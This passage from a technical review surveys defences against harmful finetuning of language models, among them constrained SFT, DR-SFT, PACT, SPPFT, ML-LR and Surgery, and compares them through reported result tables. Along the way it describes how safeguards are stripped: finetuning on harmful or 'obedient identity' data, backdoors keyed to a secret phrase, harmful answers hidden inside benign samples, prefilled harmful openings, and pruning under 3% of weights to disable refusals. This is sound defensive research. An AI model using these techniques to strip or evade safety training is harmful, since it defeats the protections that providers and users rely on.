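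Lisa also learned too little on a newer model. In *SLDR* (2026), it had harmful scores of 1.5 to 1.9 on Llama 3.1 finetuned on SST-2, as judged by a different classifier, Llama Guard 3. Its accuracy was only about 74%, compared with more than 92% in both earlier comparisons on the older Llama2-7B. The low harmful scores are less impressive given that the model got about a quarter of a simple two-way task wrong.

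Antibody's low harmful scores also depend on a low learning rate. They began to rise sharply at 0.0001, the default in the *Antidote* experiments, where Lisa and LDIFS did much worse. Antibody also takes longer to run. Safety training, which the provider does once, took 5.81 hours instead of 1.00. Each finetuning run took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, and the provider has to spend that extra time for every customer.

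## Constrained SFT: limiting change in the first tokens of an answer

Constrained SFT weights each token of an answer separately, whereas Antibody gives each training example a single weight. Its limits are tightest on the first five tokens. The provider needs no safety data, only the customer's examples and the probabilities that the safety-trained model assigns to their answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* to test the claim that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers.

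### Safety training mostly changes the opening words

Safety-trained models begin nearly all their refusals in the same few ways. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues then made the base model, which has had no safety training, begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". That alone lowered its harmful score (called the attack success rate in these papers) from 68.6 to 2.1. Qi and colleagues count only answers that GPT-4 gives the worst of five grades. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

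To test whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the researchers fed harmful answers to a base model and its safety-trained version and compared their predictions for each next token. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the KL divergence between the two was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful text 42.1% of the time, and given the first forty, it did so 57.0% of the time.

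Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Reinforcement learning grades the model's own answers, and once nearly all of them begin with a refusal, harmful continuations are rarely graded.

Harmful finetuning acts on the same few tokens. The researchers finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured, at each position t of its answers to harmful prompts,

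$$D_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where θ₀ is the safety-trained model. The divergence grew fastest at the first tokens, where the training loss and its gradient were also largest. The harmful score rose from 1.5 to 22.4 after two training steps, 76.4 after four and 87.9 after six.

Finetuning on harmless data had the same effect in a milder form. Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to open with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but answers in task datasets usually lack such an opening, which produces large gradients at the first tokens. Ten steps on Samsum, a set of chat conversations to summarise, raised the harmful score to 22.1, and several hundred more raised it only to 25.5. The researchers hypothesise that these early updates also disturb the refusal phrases.

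Safety training can also affect later tokens. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on answers that open harmfully and then refuse, which lowered its harmful score from 42.1 to 2.8 when the first five tokens of an answer were supplied. But finetuning that model on the 100 harmful examples raised its score to 55.2. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard and staged versions of training on preferred and rejected answers. Staging raised the average suppression of unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale.

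The model apparently still recognises harm later in an answer but doesn't act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this recognition is easy to detect in the model's activations when the marker that opens the assistant's turn is inserted partway through a harmful answer. It is much less clear at ordinary answer tokens.

### How the limit works

Constrained SFT replaces the usual loss on each answer token with

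$$\ell_t=-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log r_t\right),\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and r is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the safety-trained model. The constant β sets how strict the limit is at that position. Differentiating the loss gives the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by a weight:

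$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

At the start of training r is 1, so the weight is 1 and the update is the same as in SFT. The weight shrinks as the token becomes likelier than it was in the safety-trained model, and rises towards 2 as the token becomes less likely. With a very small β the loss behaves like SFT. With a large β, training almost stops raising the token's probability once it passes its original value.

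Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens two to five and 0.1 for the rest. They limit the early tokens more strictly because those tokens largely determine whether the model refuses, while most of what the customer wants to teach comes later.

Suppose that an uploaded example contains a harmful answer. At token 3, the safety-trained model would be refusing, so it gives the harmful answer's token a probability of only 0.1%. At token 50, with the harmful answer well under way, it gives the next token 5%. Training then makes both ten times as likely, so they reach 1% and 50%. The weights are now

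$$w_3=\frac{2}{1+10^{2}}\approx0.02,\qquad w_{50}=\frac{2}{1+10^{0.1}}\approx0.89$$

The early token's weight in training has fallen by 98% while the harmful opening is still very unlikely. The model trains on the late token almost normally. The table gives the weights for other changes in probability.

| Token's probability compared with the safety-trained model | Token 1 (β = 0.5) | Tokens 2–5 (β = 2) | Later tokens (β = 0.1) |
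|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 10 times | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 100 times | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

The limit applies to a ratio, so it restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. A token that starts at 30% can become at most 3.3 times as likely, so even at positions two to five its weight never falls below about 0.17. This favours safety if harmful openings start out much less likely than useful ones.

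The method also adds little computation. The answers in the upload don't change, so the provider can run the safety-trained model over them once and store one probability per token. LDIFS, by contrast, compares the two models' internal features at every training step.

### The 2024 experiments

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, both now old, on three harmful datasets and three harmless ones. The first harmful dataset had 100 openly harmful examples. The second taught the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient and to open every answer with agreement. The third planted a backdoor by pairing harmful prompts with harmful answers if the prompt contained a secret phrase, and with refusals otherwise. The harmless tasks were summarising dialogues (Samsum), writing SQL database queries, and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The harmfulness scores below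 are means of three runs.

| Finetuning data | Llama-2: SFT | Llama-2: constrained | Gemma: SFT | Gemma: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Obedient identity | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Backdoor, with the phrase | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| Samsum | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| SQL | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

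The next table gives the task scores. GSM8K is scored on accuracy, and the other two on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer.

| Task | Llama-2: before | SFT | Constrained | Gemma: before | SFT | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| SQL | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

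The only large loss was on GSM8K with Llama-2, where constrained SFT produced about a quarter less improvement than SFT. No dataset combined a useful task with harmful examples, so these experiments don't show how well the method works when a customer's upload contains both.

Qi and colleagues also tried the same β at every position on Llama-2.

| β | Harmful score: harmful examples | Harmful score: obedient identity | Accuracy: GSM8K |
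|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (SFT) | 88.9 | 79.5 | 41.7% |
| 0.1 throughout | 86.2 | 41.6 | 39.4% |
| 0.5 throughout | 7.2 | 17.1 | 34.8% |
| 2 throughout | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.1% |
| 0.5, then 2, then 0.1 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 37.4% |

A strict limit on every token kept the model safe but left it far worse at mathematics than before finetuning. Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty on whole answers had a similar drawback when it stopped a model from learning swapped algebra. The graded limits gave lower harmful scores and higher accuracy than a setting of 0.5 throughout, which supports limiting early tokens more strictly. A stronger test would have applied the strict limit to five tokens in the middle of the answer instead.

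On GSM8K, applying the weak limit of 0.1 on every token lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, and tightening it on the first five tokens lowered accuracy by another 2.0. About half the loss therefore comes from the limit on later tokens, which hardly improves safety on the harmful examples.

### How much of the protection comes from a gentle start

At the first step every weight is 1, so a large early update can damage the refusals before the limit takes effect. Constrained SFT therefore starts with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps. The SFT baseline in the main results had no warm-up. Qi and colleagues separated the two effects on Llama-2, with these harmful scores:

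| Finetuning data | SFT | SFT with warm-up | Constrained, no warm-up | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Obedient identity | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Samsum | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| SQL | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

On Samsum, nearly all the improvement comes from the warm-up, which doesn't lower the task score. A provider worried only about harmless uploads could use SFT with a warm-up and avoid the loss of accuracy on GSM8K. Against harmful examples, a warm-up alone does nothing, but limiting change in the first tokens works much better when combined with a warm-up.

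Some other groups may have found little safety benefit from constrained SFT because they didn't use a warm-up. In *LookAhead Tuning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) finetuned the same Llama-2 model on Samsum, and it gave unsafe answers to 30.9% of harmful prompts after SFT and 30.3% after constrained SFT. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* reports 22.1% and 20.0% for the same model and task. Both pairs resemble Qi and colleagues' result without a warm-up. On GSM8K, Liu and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy from 42.9% to 35.6%, a larger loss than Qi and colleagues found.

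Liu and colleagues' own method protects the first tokens by adding a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem." to the start of each training answer and telling the model in the prompt that the answer will begin this way. The model can then predict the opening easily, so those tokens produce little gradient. On Samsum this reduced unsafe answers to 3.3%, and GSM8K accuracy was 40.8%. Training took 2.56% longer than SFT. Liu and colleagues finetuned only on harmless data, so their results don't show how well the method works when an upload contains harmful examples.

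### Tasks that need a different opening

A strict limit on the first tokens should cause the most trouble when the customer wants answers to open in an unusual way. Suppose the customer's format requires a second token that the safety-trained model gives a probability of 0.1%. By the time finetuning raises that probability to 1%, the token's weight is only 0.02, so the model may never learn to use it reliably.

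A fixed format isn't always a problem, though. In the SQL task, constrained SFT came within a point of SFT on both models. A plausible reason is that only the first token of a query is hard to guess, and that token has the looser limit of 0.5.

One-word labels are another hard case in principle, because the whole answer falls within the restricted positions. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested two such tasks, SST-2 (sentiment) and AG News (news topics), along with GSM8K on several newer models. In each case, 10% of the 5,000 examples were harmful. The harmful scores come from two sets of harmful prompts, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, with the classifier Llama Guard 3 as judge. Each cell in the last two columns gives SFT first and constrained SFT second.

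| Model and task | Accuracy: before | SFT | Constrained | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 87.2% | 95.9% | 92.3% | 92.7 / 15.9 | 95.0 / 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 83.2% | 89.9% | 89.3% | 83.7 / 16.9 | 95.0 / 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 56.6% | 81.7% | 56.0% | 71.3 / 10.9 | 94.5 / 80.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.4% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 81.5 / 61.3 | 87.0 / 78.5 |
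| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 73.5% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 89.5 / 26.5 | 86.0 / 42.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 42.8% | 46.4% | 43.7% | 63.3 / 13.1 | 77.0 / 34.5 |

The limit lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on SST-2 and only 0.6 on AG News, so a model can still learn one-word labels under it. The untuned model got most of the items right, so these words were probably among its likely answers before finetuning.

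Results were most erratic on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing with constrained SFT, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B scored higher than with SFT. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* reports only a small loss for Qwen2.5-7B on a modified version of GSM8K, from 76.1% to 74.8%, so the failure to learn is not typical of the model. Much of the 25-point gain with SFT may have come from learning the answer format the test required, and limiting change in the first tokens could prevent the model from learning it.

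Constrained SFT also gave weaker protection than in 2024. It lowered every harmful score in the table, but at least a third of the answers on HarmBench were still harmful, and for two of the models nearly four-fifths were.

### Harm later in the answer

The position limits are designed for harmful content that starts at the beginning of an answer. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* tests training examples in which a harmful answer follows a harmless one. The first five tokens then belong to the harmless part, so the harmful part gets only the weak limit of 0.1.

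The paper also proposes a replacement, DR-SFT, which looks for harmful tokens wherever they occur. It uses two reference models: the safety-trained model and a copy that the provider has deliberately made unsafe. Let q be the probability that the safety-trained model gives to a token, divided by the probability from the unsafe copy. At the paper's setting of β = 0.001, the weight on the token's gradient is approximately

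$$w\approx\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{2q}{1+q}\right)$$

A token that both models find equally likely keeps its full weight. One that is ten times as likely under the unsafe copy gets a weight of 0.18. These are the harmful scores with openly harmful examples and with harmful answers hidden in two tasks:

| Model | Harmful data | SFT | Constrained | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Open | 87.8 | 25.2 | 2.1 |
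| | Hidden in GSM8K | 42.2 | 20.3 | 1.3 |
| | Hidden in Samsum | 77.2 | 74.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open | 95.1 | 21.5 | 1.8 |
| | Hidden in GSM8K | 81.2 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| | Hidden in Samsum | 83.3 | 74.1 | 40.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Open | 91.5 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| | Hidden in GSM8K | 91.5 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| | Hidden in Samsum | 90.0 | 82.7 | 75.4 |

Constrained SFT removed most of the harm from openly harmful examples but very little when the harmful answers were hidden in Samsum. With GSM8K it still removed between a third and a half, so position alone doesn't explain the failure. DR-SFT did better in every case, but its task score was up to about 4 points lower than SFT's. It also depends on the unsafe copy's training. If that training didn't cover the attacker's kind of harm, both references may give the harmful tokens similar probabilities, and the method will then miss them.

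### Longer training

The weights in constrained SFT become small but never reach zero, so a long enough run can still greatly change the probabilities of the early tokens. If each step raises a token's log-probability in proportion to its weight, the ratio r eventually grows roughly as the number of steps to the power 1/β. For β = 2, a hundred times as many steps make r about ten times as large. Qi and colleagues' run on 100 harmful examples took at most 50 steps. Wang and colleagues' settings imply about 7,500 steps, which may be one reason their harmful scores were higher.

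*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of erosion for a method from Qi and colleagues' paper, which it calls DeepAlign. On Llama-3.1-8B finetuned with 100 harmful examples, the harmful score rose from 4.6 after 5 epochs to 10.8 after 10 and 26.4 after 20. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B followed the same pattern. It is unclear which method Zhang, Ma and colleagues ran, because their text describes the limit on first tokens but their formula is for training on harmful openings followed by refusals.

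### Limiting particular words instead of positions

Wang and colleagues' own method, PACT, protects certain tokens at every position in the answer. To choose them, the researchers compared a safety-trained model with its base model on safe answers to harmful prompts and kept the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most. They include "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Making these tokens more likely in the base model cut its harmful score from 33.5 to 0.5, while doing the same for 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the chosen tokens raised the score only to 41.5.

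PACT adds a KL penalty on just these tokens to the SFT loss. As with LDIFS, the reference model is a poor guide to refusal once it has read part of a harmful answer. PACT therefore blends its predictions with those it makes without seeing the customer's prompt, mostly at the start of the answer. Adding the parts one at a time on AG News gave these results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Penalty | Accuracy | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
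|---|---|---|---|
| KL on all tokens | 89.3% | 36.7 | 73.0 |
| KL on 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 25.9 | 69.0 |
| Heavier weights on the most important | 89.2% | 18.9 | 51.5 |
| Blended reference | 88.7% | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Blending mostly at the start (PACT) | 89.1% | 5.8 | 13.5 |

The blended reference, rather than the choice of fewer words, brought the largest improvement. On the GSM8K run where constrained SFT learned nothing, PACT reached 80.9% accuracy and a HarmBench score of 29.5. The word list is mostly English refusal phrases, so a model that refuses in other words or languages would probably need its own list.

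### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so their first tokens are rarely a refusal. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models from DeepSeek's R1 family open most responses to harmful prompts with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refuse. If a provider applied unchanged constrained SFT to such a model, the strict limits on the first tokens would mostly preserve this neutral opening.

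The first tokens of an answer still affect safety in reasoning models. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the models' activations pointed in directions associated with refusal. On harmful prompts, this signal dropped sharply at the first generated token in reasoning models but not in comparable models without reasoning. Forcing the 8-billion-parameter model to begin with the word "Safety" lowered its harmful score from 37.4 to 4.5. A longer safety phrase lowered the score less, to 10.5, and raised errors on a test of over-refusal from 5.2% to 22.4%.

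*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a classifier can often predict from a reasoning model's internal state whether the model will refuse, before the model has written any visible thoughts. The decision may therefore form largely while the model processes the prompt, and a limit on output probabilities would protect it only indirectly. Neither study tested constrained SFT. A provider adapting it to reasoning models would have to decide whether to put the strict limits at the start of the reasoning, the final answer or both.

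## Freezing or slowing selected layers, modules and attention heads

Unlike constrained SFT, which restricts particular tokens in the answer, some defences restrict particular parts of the network. If a model's refusals depend on a limited set of weights, a provider could freeze those weights and train the rest on the customer's task. Plain freezing needs no penalty or safety data during the run. But the provider has to know which weights to freeze, and researchers using different methods have found different ones.

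### Freezing individual weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama2-7B-chat for weights that matter for refusing and for little else. They gave each weight an importance score, which estimates how much the model's loss on an example x would change if that weight were zero:

$$I(W_{ij},x)=\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

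They averaged this score over harmful instructions that the model had refused, and separately over ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. A weight counted as safety-critical if it ranked near the top on the first set but not on the second. The researchers call these weights neurons, although each is a single entry in a matrix.

The second condition was essential for preserving general accuracy. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores, regardless of the other ranking, disabled the model's safeguards but also lowered its average accuracy on six general benchmarks from 58% to about 35%. With both conditions, removing less than 3% of the weights made the model answer nearly every harmful prompt, and average accuracy stayed above 50%.

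If so few weights carry the safeguards, freezing them should protect the model. Wei and colleagues tested this by finetuning the model on 10, 50 or 100 harmless Alpaca examples while freezing a growing share of the weights with the highest safety scores. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that the finetuned model did not refuse.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
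|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing clearly helped only with 10 examples. With 100 examples, freezing two-thirds of the model lowered the score by 5 points, which is within the margin of error for 100 prompts. The scoring counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, even if the answer is muddled. Wei and colleagues report no task accuracy alongside these scores.

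Their explanation, taken from earlier work, is that finetuning may build alternative pathways around the frozen weights. This remains a hypothesis because they did not trace any such pathway, but two examples show how one could arise. In the two-parameter model that refuses with probability σ(abx), finetuning can weaken refusals even when a is frozen, by moving b to zero. In a real weight matrix, each output is a sum over many entries, so if the frozen entries add 3 to some signal for refusing, finetuning can adjust the free entries to subtract 3.

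### SPPFT: freezing a block of whole layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, froze whole layers instead. Their method, SPPFT (safely partial-parameter fine-tuning), freezes one contiguous block of layers near the middle of the network and trains the rest.

To find the block, they use the fact that every question goes into the same prompt template, so the last token is always the same. Its activations start out identical for all questions and differ later only because the layers mix in information from the question. The search then has four steps:

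1. Feed 100 ordinary and 100 harmful questions to the model and record the last token's activation vector at every layer.
2. At each layer, measure the average angle between the vectors for an ordinary and a harmful question, and subtract the average angle between those for two ordinary questions. In the first few layers the difference is close to zero. Further on it widens and then levels off, and the stretch where it widens is the first estimate of the block.
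3. Count how many of 721 harmless questions the model refuses because they contain a dangerous-sounding verb.
4. Multiply all the weights in the estimated block by a constant slightly above 1 and count again. Move the upper end of the block one layer at a time and keep the position with the most refusals, then do the same for the lower end.

Llama-2-7B-chat normally refused 169 of the 721 questions. With the weights in the block multiplied by 1.15, the search went as follows (layers count from 0):

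| Moving the upper end | 9–12 | 9–13 | 9–14 | 9–15 | 9–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 187 | 227 | **237** | 218 | 219 |
| **Moving the lower end** | **8–14** | **7–14** | **6–14** | **5–14** | **4–14** |
| Refusals | 263 | 268 | **297** | 189 | 202 |

The block is therefore layers 6 to 14. Li and colleagues count wrongly refused questions because the number of harmful prompts answered is too coarse a guide. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, strengthening layers 7 to 12 cut the number of harmful prompts answered from 29 to 9, and strengthening layer 6 as well left it at 9.

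The same procedure gave layers 6–12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–11 of 18 in Gemma-2B and 11–15 of 32 in Phi-3-mini, so the block makes up between a sixth and a third of the layers. For Phi-3-mini, weakening the layers instead of strengthening them led to the same block. The versions of the Llama and Gemma models without safety training showed no widening angle, which suggests that safety training produces the widening.

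A search that moves one end of the block at a time can stop at a local peak and miss a better block. It also finds the layers that increase refusals when strengthened, which may not be the layers whose changes reduce refusals after finetuning. Li and colleagues mention a concurrent method that looks for safety layers by removing layers and testing the remaining model. It picked an entirely different range for Llama-2-chat.

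### What SPPFT protected against

The finetuning experiments test the block better than the search does. Li and colleagues trained all four models on three datasets that contained no harmful requests. The first had 1,000 ordinary answers on finance and general topics. The second had 4,000 answers that all opened with "Sure, the answer is:". The third mixed ordinary examples with backdoor examples, in which the same opening followed a trigger phrase. As a further comparison, they froze scattered weights chosen by Wei and colleagues' method, in the same proportion as the block.

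The table averages the published figures over the four models. The harmful score here is the percentage of 520 harmful questions that the model answered rather than refused. It averaged 2.8% before finetuning. The task score is ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap similar to ROUGE-1.

| Finetuning data | Harmful score: SFT | Scattered weights frozen | SPPFT | ROUGE-L: SFT | Scattered weights frozen | SPPFT |
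|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 28.3 | 28.1 | 6.3 | 0.274 | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| Agreeable openings | 60.8 | 59.0 | 5.6 | 0.276 | 0.290 | 0.300 |
| Backdoor | 60.5 | 59.1 | 7.0 | 0.291 | 0.293 | 0.298 |

Freezing the block prevented most of the damage in every case, while freezing the same number of scattered weights prevented almost none. SPPFT does not seem to lower the task score on average, though Llama-2's fell from 0.270 to 0.248 on the ordinary answers. The task score is a weak measure, however, because Li and colleagues give no score from before finetuning, so we can't tell how much the models learned under either method. None of the datasets required a new skill such as school mathematics, on which LDIFS and often Lisa lost the most accuracy.

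Freezing also helped when preference training rewarded harmful answers. This training works differently from SFT but puts the same weights at risk. Harmful scores on the four models were between 26 and 42 without freezing and between 10 and 17 with it.

Openly harmful examples were harder to defend against. Li and colleagues added 50, 100 or 200 of them to 1,000 ordinary examples and compared SPPFT with SFT and Lisa, which alternates between training on safety data and on user data.

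| Model | Method | 50 harmful | 100 harmful | 200 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | SFT | 26.0 | 53.7 | 93.5 |
| | Lisa | 20.7 | 41.4 | 80.3 |
| | SPPFT | 7.9 | 25.6 | 68.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | SFT | 59.4 | 90.7 | 98.8 |
| | Lisa | 41.9 | 61.3 | 87.4 |
| | SPPFT | 8.1 | 23.3 | 78.8 |

On Llama-2, SPPFT prevented about three-quarters of the rise in harmfulness with 50 harmful examples but only about a quarter with 200. On Phi-3-mini, the share prevented fell from almost nine-tenths to a fifth. Li and colleagues give no task scores for these runs, so part of the protection could come from slower learning.

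Lisa probably did worse here than it could have. The researchers kept its default cycle of 100 steps on safety data and 900 on user data, but three passes through 1,050 to 1,200 examples in batches of four take only about 790 to 900 steps. If the runs followed the stated settings, Lisa trained on safety data only once, at the start.

### Why a block held when scattered weights did not

The share of the model frozen doesn't explain why SPPFT succeeded where Wei and colleagues failed. They froze up to 67% of the weights without stopping the loss of safety, whereas SPPFT froze only a sixth to a third of the layers. Freezing the same proportion of scattered weights as SPPFT failed on the same data.

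The position of the frozen layers clearly affects the harmful score. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the agreeable openings produced a score of 42.7 with SFT and 6.2 with layers 6–12 frozen. When Li and colleagues instead froze the 19 layers after that block, more than half the network, the score was 33.7. Freezing the six layers before the block produced a score of 65.8, well above SFT, possibly because the layers left free, including the safety layers, then had to change more to fit the data.

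The arrangement of frozen weights may also matter. Scattered freezing leaves free weights in every layer, so finetuning can still change what each layer computes. A wholly frozen block still gives the same output for the same input, but finetuning can work around it by changing earlier layers, which alter the block's input, or later layers, which alter how the network uses its output. Later layers also receive information from before the block directly, because each layer adds its result to its input rather than replacing it. Freezing a whole block therefore makes alternative pathways harder to build, but not impossible.

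How strongly finetuning pushes the model towards such a pathway depends on the type of data. On Phi-3-mini, the agreeable openings raised the harmful score to 87.7 with SFT, while SPPFT held it at 3.3. With 200 harmful examples, the score was 98.8 with SFT and 78.8 with SPPFT. SFT did similar damage with both datasets, but the agreeable openings never train the model to answer a harmful question. They weaken refusals as a side effect, which freezing the layers seems to prevent. Harmful examples reward the loss of refusal directly, so training continues until refusals weaken through another pathway.

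The remaining factor is the amount of training. Wei and colleagues' SFT run on 100 harmless examples reached a harmful score of 94, while Li and colleagues' run on 1,000 ordinary answers reached 10.6 on the same model. Both datasets consist of harmless instructions and answers, so Wei and colleagues must have trained more aggressively, counted answers as harmful more readily, or both. Harmless datasets also vary a good deal in their effects. In tests by Huang and colleagues, SST-2 alone hardly changed the harmful score.

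Li and colleagues found that freezing whole layers works better than freezing scattered weights under gentle training on harmless data. Their comparison doesn't establish whether freezing whole layers would have worked in Wei and colleagues' 100-example run. Repeating that run with the block of layers frozen would answer this and would take little compute.

For a provider whose customers mostly upload harmless data, SPPFT still has practical advantages. The provider runs the search once per model, and it needs only the first few tokens of each answer. During finetuning, the training program can skip the weight updates for the frozen layers, which saves memory and some time. With LoRA, the provider would leave the adapters off those layers, although Li and colleagues tested the method with full finetuning.

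### ML-LR: a lower learning rate for the sensitive parts

A provider can train some weights more slowly instead of freezing them. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Secure Tuning*, proposed this for customers who upload only harmless data. Their method, ML-LR (modular layer-wise learning rate), works on modules, which are the seven weight matrices in each layer. Four are in the attention part (query, key, value and output) and three are in the feed-forward part.

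Testing a module by damaging it and reading the model's answers is difficult because a damaged model often produces gibberish. Du and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless instructions by the model's last-layer activations. For its data, they took 200 harmful instructions and made each one harmless by changing as few words as possible, for instance replacing "exploit vulnerabilities" with "enhance security measures". They trained the classifier on half of these pairs, and it classified the other half with at least 97.5% accuracy on all four models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna.

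They then set half of a module's rows or columns to zero and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. Three patterns emerged:

- Modules in early layers were more sensitive than modules in later ones.
- Query and key matrices were more sensitive than the other five types.
- Two groups of modules that were each robust alone could be sensitive together. Damaging the output matrix in layer 0 or layer 1 of Llama2-7B had little effect, but damaging both had a large one.

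Because of the third pattern, a provider can't just rank modules one by one. Du and colleagues' search instead adds modules to a set and checks the classifier's accuracy as the set grows. It starts from the last layer and never goes past the middle of the network. The modules in the final set can all lose half their entries without affecting the classifier. During finetuning, these modules get the normal learning rate and everything else gets a lower one.

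Compared with SFT on general instructions, ML-LR lowered the attack success rate by an average of 37.91% and harmfulness by 1.45 points on a five-point scale. On a mathematics task with newly defined operator symbols, the reductions were 11.48% and 0.40 points. Du and colleagues report that task performance was comparable to SFT's in both cases. None of the training data was harmful, so these 2024 results do not show how well ML-LR works when a user uploads data containing harmful examples.

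The classifier is the weakest part of the argument. Like the linear probes in the CLIP experiments, it shows what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it. Wei and colleagues had found that the two differ. In Llama2-7B-chat, more than half of the attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention layer) carried enough information to separate harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of general accuracy, removing the heads that did this best weakened the safeguards less than removing weights chosen by importance score.

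Early layers may also be sensitive in general, not only for detecting harm. Damage to them passes through every later layer, so it would probably disrupt a classifier for any subject. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that the first few layers were unrelated to detecting harm.

The two methods nevertheless protect overlapping layers. ML-LR slows the first half of the network, which is layers 0 to 15 in Llama2-7B, and the block that SPPFT freezes in the chat version of that model lies entirely within that half. Slowing layers protects them less than freezing does. With plain gradient descent, weights that move at a tenth of the speed get about as far in ten times as many steps, so the benefit should shrink as training gets longer.

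### Freeze+: separating shared weights from safety weights

Freeze+ again works on small units, sorting them by whether they matter for safety, usefulness, both, or neither (redundant units). This sorting makes the trade-off in any freezing method explicit. Freezing units that matter only for safety should reduce accuracy only slightly, and redundant units are available for learning the customer's task. Units that matter for both are difficult to handle because freezing them slows learning, while leaving them trainable exposes the safeguards.

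That group may be large. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, their model lost much of its general accuracy along with its safeguards, so many of those weights must serve both purposes. Freeze+ could also fail for the same reason as their own attempt at freezing. If its frozen units are scattered through the network, each layer keeps free weights that can offset the frozen ones.

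### Surgery: a penalty on attention heads

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, lets every model parameter change but penalises one aspect of how attention heads behave. It is based on attention sinks. For each token in a text, an attention head assigns attention weights, which sum to 1, to that token and the ones before it. These weights set how much information the head takes from each token. In most language models, many heads put a large share of the weight on one token, regardless of its meaning. This token, usually the first, is called the attention sink.

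Liu and colleagues define a head's sink value α as the average weight that the other tokens give to the sink. They measure it on harmful prompts followed by harmful answers, and again on harmful prompts followed by refusals. The difference is the sink divergence of head h:

$$d_h=\alpha_h(\text{harmful answers})-\alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

About half the heads have a positive divergence and half a negative one. Surgery adds a penalty on the positive values to the ordinary loss, averaged over all the heads H:

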